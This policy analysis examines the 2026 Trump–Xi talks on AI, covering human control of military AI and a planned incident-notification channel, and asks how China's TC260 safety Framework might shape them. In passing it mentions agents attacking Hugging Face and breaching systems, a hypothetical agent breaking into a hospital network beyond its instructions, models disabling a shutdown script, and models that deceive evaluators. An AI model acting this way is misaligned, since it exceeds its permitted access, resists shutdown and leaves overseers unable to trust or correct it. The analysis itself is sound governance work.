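The main public result on AI from the talks between Trump and Xi was an understanding about its military use. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Neither government put this into a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. The article also discusses what would count as human involvement, which could mean a commander approving a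 whole operation or each strike within it.

The incident channel was also unfinished. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the Brazilian news magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* that officials still had to settle the details.

### Where the agenda and the Framework overlap

Most subjects in the talks have some counterpart in the Framework.

| Subject | Who raised it in public | Closest material in the Framework |
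|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Bessent, May 2026 | Weapons misuse (1.0), extremists' access to weapons knowledge (2.0) |
| Notification of incidents | Bessent, September 2026 | Sharing information about incidents (1.0) |
| Uncontrollable agents | Bessent, September 2026 | International consensus on preventing loss of control (3.0) |
| Testing before release | Bessent, November 2026 | Developers' tests and reports (1.0), models that deceive evaluators (3.0) |
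| Human control of military decisions | Bessent, November 2026 | Only the general principle of human control (2.0) |

The middle column is evidence that the Framework did not set the agenda. The public proposals came from the American Treasury secretary, who had no obvious reason to take them from a Chinese standards committee. Chinese officials say much less about the talks, so they may have proposed some of the same subjects in private, but neither side has said that they used the Framework to do so.

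No participant is known to have cited the Framework in the talks. The passages on AI in the two governments' September statements do not mention it either, but this is weak evidence because such statements are short and seldom refer to technical texts. Guo's remarks are more informative. He had cited Framework 3.0 to reporters on 15 September, but two weeks later, when asked about the US–China dialogue itself, he presented the dialogue as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). That phrase comes from the leaders' diplomacy. CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University, had used it in May to describe the new vision promoted at the Beijing summit.

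The security incidents of summer 2026 explain the September agenda better than a risk list does. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026), published during Xi's visit, lists the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, breaches by Anthropic's models, and cases involving Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3. These incidents, all within a few months, were enough to show governments why they might want to warn each other. The case involving Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also made it harder for Beijing to treat the problem as an American one.

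The two sides agreed to talk in May, before the Hugging Face attack in July, so the incidents cannot explain that decision. They probably do explain why a general dialogue had added an incident channel by September. They may also explain part of the overlap with Framework 3.0, if its drafters and the negotiators were responding to the same events.

The Framework is more likely to have influenced an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, two months after Framework 2.0 was published. The meeting was the thirteenth round of a dialogue on AI and security between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and American experts. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), more than 30 members discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and compared what each side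 meant by "loss of control". TC260 had just published a grading method and made human control the first of its principles for trustworthy AI, so the Chinese experts very likely knew the text. Whether they used it in Dubai is unconfirmed, and after twelve earlier rounds the participants could have arrived at both subjects by themselves.

### The UN, the Shanghai organisation and standards bodies

When a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, Guo repeated that China supports the UN as the main channel. The General Assembly created a UN forum for this purpose, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025. The Assembly scheduled the forum's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. All member states can take part, but the forum cannot impose rules on them.

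There is no public sign that the UN dialogue has taken up the Framework, and Chinese diplomats at other UN meetings have preferred Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The dialogue would still suit a voluntary risk framework, since governments compare what they are doing there and China could present the text without asking anyone to sign it.

WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China champions, seems a more natural venue for the Framework. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, before TC260 had published the Framework's second edition, and TC260 recommended it by name in the third. So far, there is clearer evidence that diplomacy has influenced the Framework than the reverse. That could change if WAICO offered the text to its members as model guidance. A government with few AI specialists would get a long list of risks and countermeasures in English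 for free, and could leave out the parts it disliked. WAICO is not known to have decided to do this.

WAICO's endorsement could also deter some countries. On 16 November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had signed. Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that no one should form closed, exclusive circles or draw ideological lines, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. Governments that have signed an American declaration may hesitate to adopt Chinese guidance that contains a complaint about American export controls. Trump is also unlikely to support the guidance. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

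China can also promote its frameworks less publicly, through international standards bodies. TC260 is the Chinese counterpart of SC 27, the information security subcommittee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Chinese experts can propose new work in SC 27, but a proposal needs other countries' votes and experts willing to help write it. A survey of risks as broad as the Framework would be hard to get through this process. The grading method or the planned standard on agents would fit better.

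If the Framework succeeded by this route, its influence would also be hard to see. For example, TC260 could turn its grading method into a national standard, Chinese experts could propose it to ISO, and specialists from a dozen countries could rewrite it over three years. The result might still contain the three factors from Framework 2.0, but other governments would adopt it as an ISO standard, and few of the officials using it would know where the factors came from.

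No foreign government or standards body is known to have adopted the Framework or published a formal comparison of it with its own rules. NIST has worked with Singapore and Japan on "crosswalks", documents that match the terms and recommendations in its own framework with those in theirs, so that a company following one text can see how much of the other it already meets. Sheehan and Singer's comparison of Framework 2.0 with NIST's framework is useful to analysts, but neither the Chinese nor the US government has endorsed it. An official crosswalk would be a modest project and much better evidence of foreign uptake than a favourable remark from a diplomat.

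### Shared terms and limited trust

The strongest argument that the Framework could be useful in future talks is that narrow agreements need definitions more than trust. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at CISS, told The Straits Times that the notification system requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He recommended contact points, emergency procedures and a protocol for classifying incidents.

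The Framework could help most with classifying incidents. Suppose a Chinese company's agent, running a routine task for a customer, breaks into an American hospital's network. American officials might call this a cyberattack and ask first who ordered it, while Chinese officials might call it a loss of control and say nobody ordered it. If the two sides had already agreed on a category for agents that exceed their instructions, they could exchange the basic facts within an hour and argue about blame later.

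The United States and China would also have to agree on which incidents to exclude. Bessent first spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, but both governments then announced a channel for "incidents" without that condition. Under the Chinese word *anquan*, a chatbot that produces banned political content could count as a safety incident, and U.S. officials would not want a call about it. The American term "super intelligence" is too narrow, because an official who took it literally might ignore an ordinary agent that had caused serious damage. TC260's three classes of risk would not settle what to exclude, but negotiators could mark which entries in them belong in the channel.

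An American who was told in 2024 that runaway AI was an academic worry can now point to the Framework, an official Chinese text that describes models disabling a shutdown script. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Framework records this change in the Chinese position in enough detail for a negotiator to ask useful questions about it, though it may not have caused the change.

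Shared terms may not help much if the two governments disagree mainly about power. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (training one model on another's output). The agencies said Beijing probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent then told CNBC that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was to stay ahead.

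Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Framework is unlikely to remove this suspicion. If negotiators introduced the whole text, its entry on export controls would give Chinese officials a reason to bring up chips, much as they did in Geneva. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Negotiators who agree would do better to borrow individual definitions from the Framework than to discuss it as a whole.

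A channel can also fail when both sides understand each other's terms. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who studies AI governance, told The Straits Times that the question is whether the two sides will use the new system. He also noted the lack of private-sector involvement, which matters because a company will usually know about a runaway agent before its government does. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for building a habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

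Distrust has kept the agreements short and vague, with no public definition of an incident or of human involvement in a military decision, but it has not prevented agreement altogether. The governments announced the incident channel less than three weeks after the accusations about copying, and the chip restrictions did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. The Framework could help officials write the missing definitions, if the people running the talks want them. Its influence would be fairly easy to recognise if a first draft of the incident protocol used a category or grading factor from TC260.
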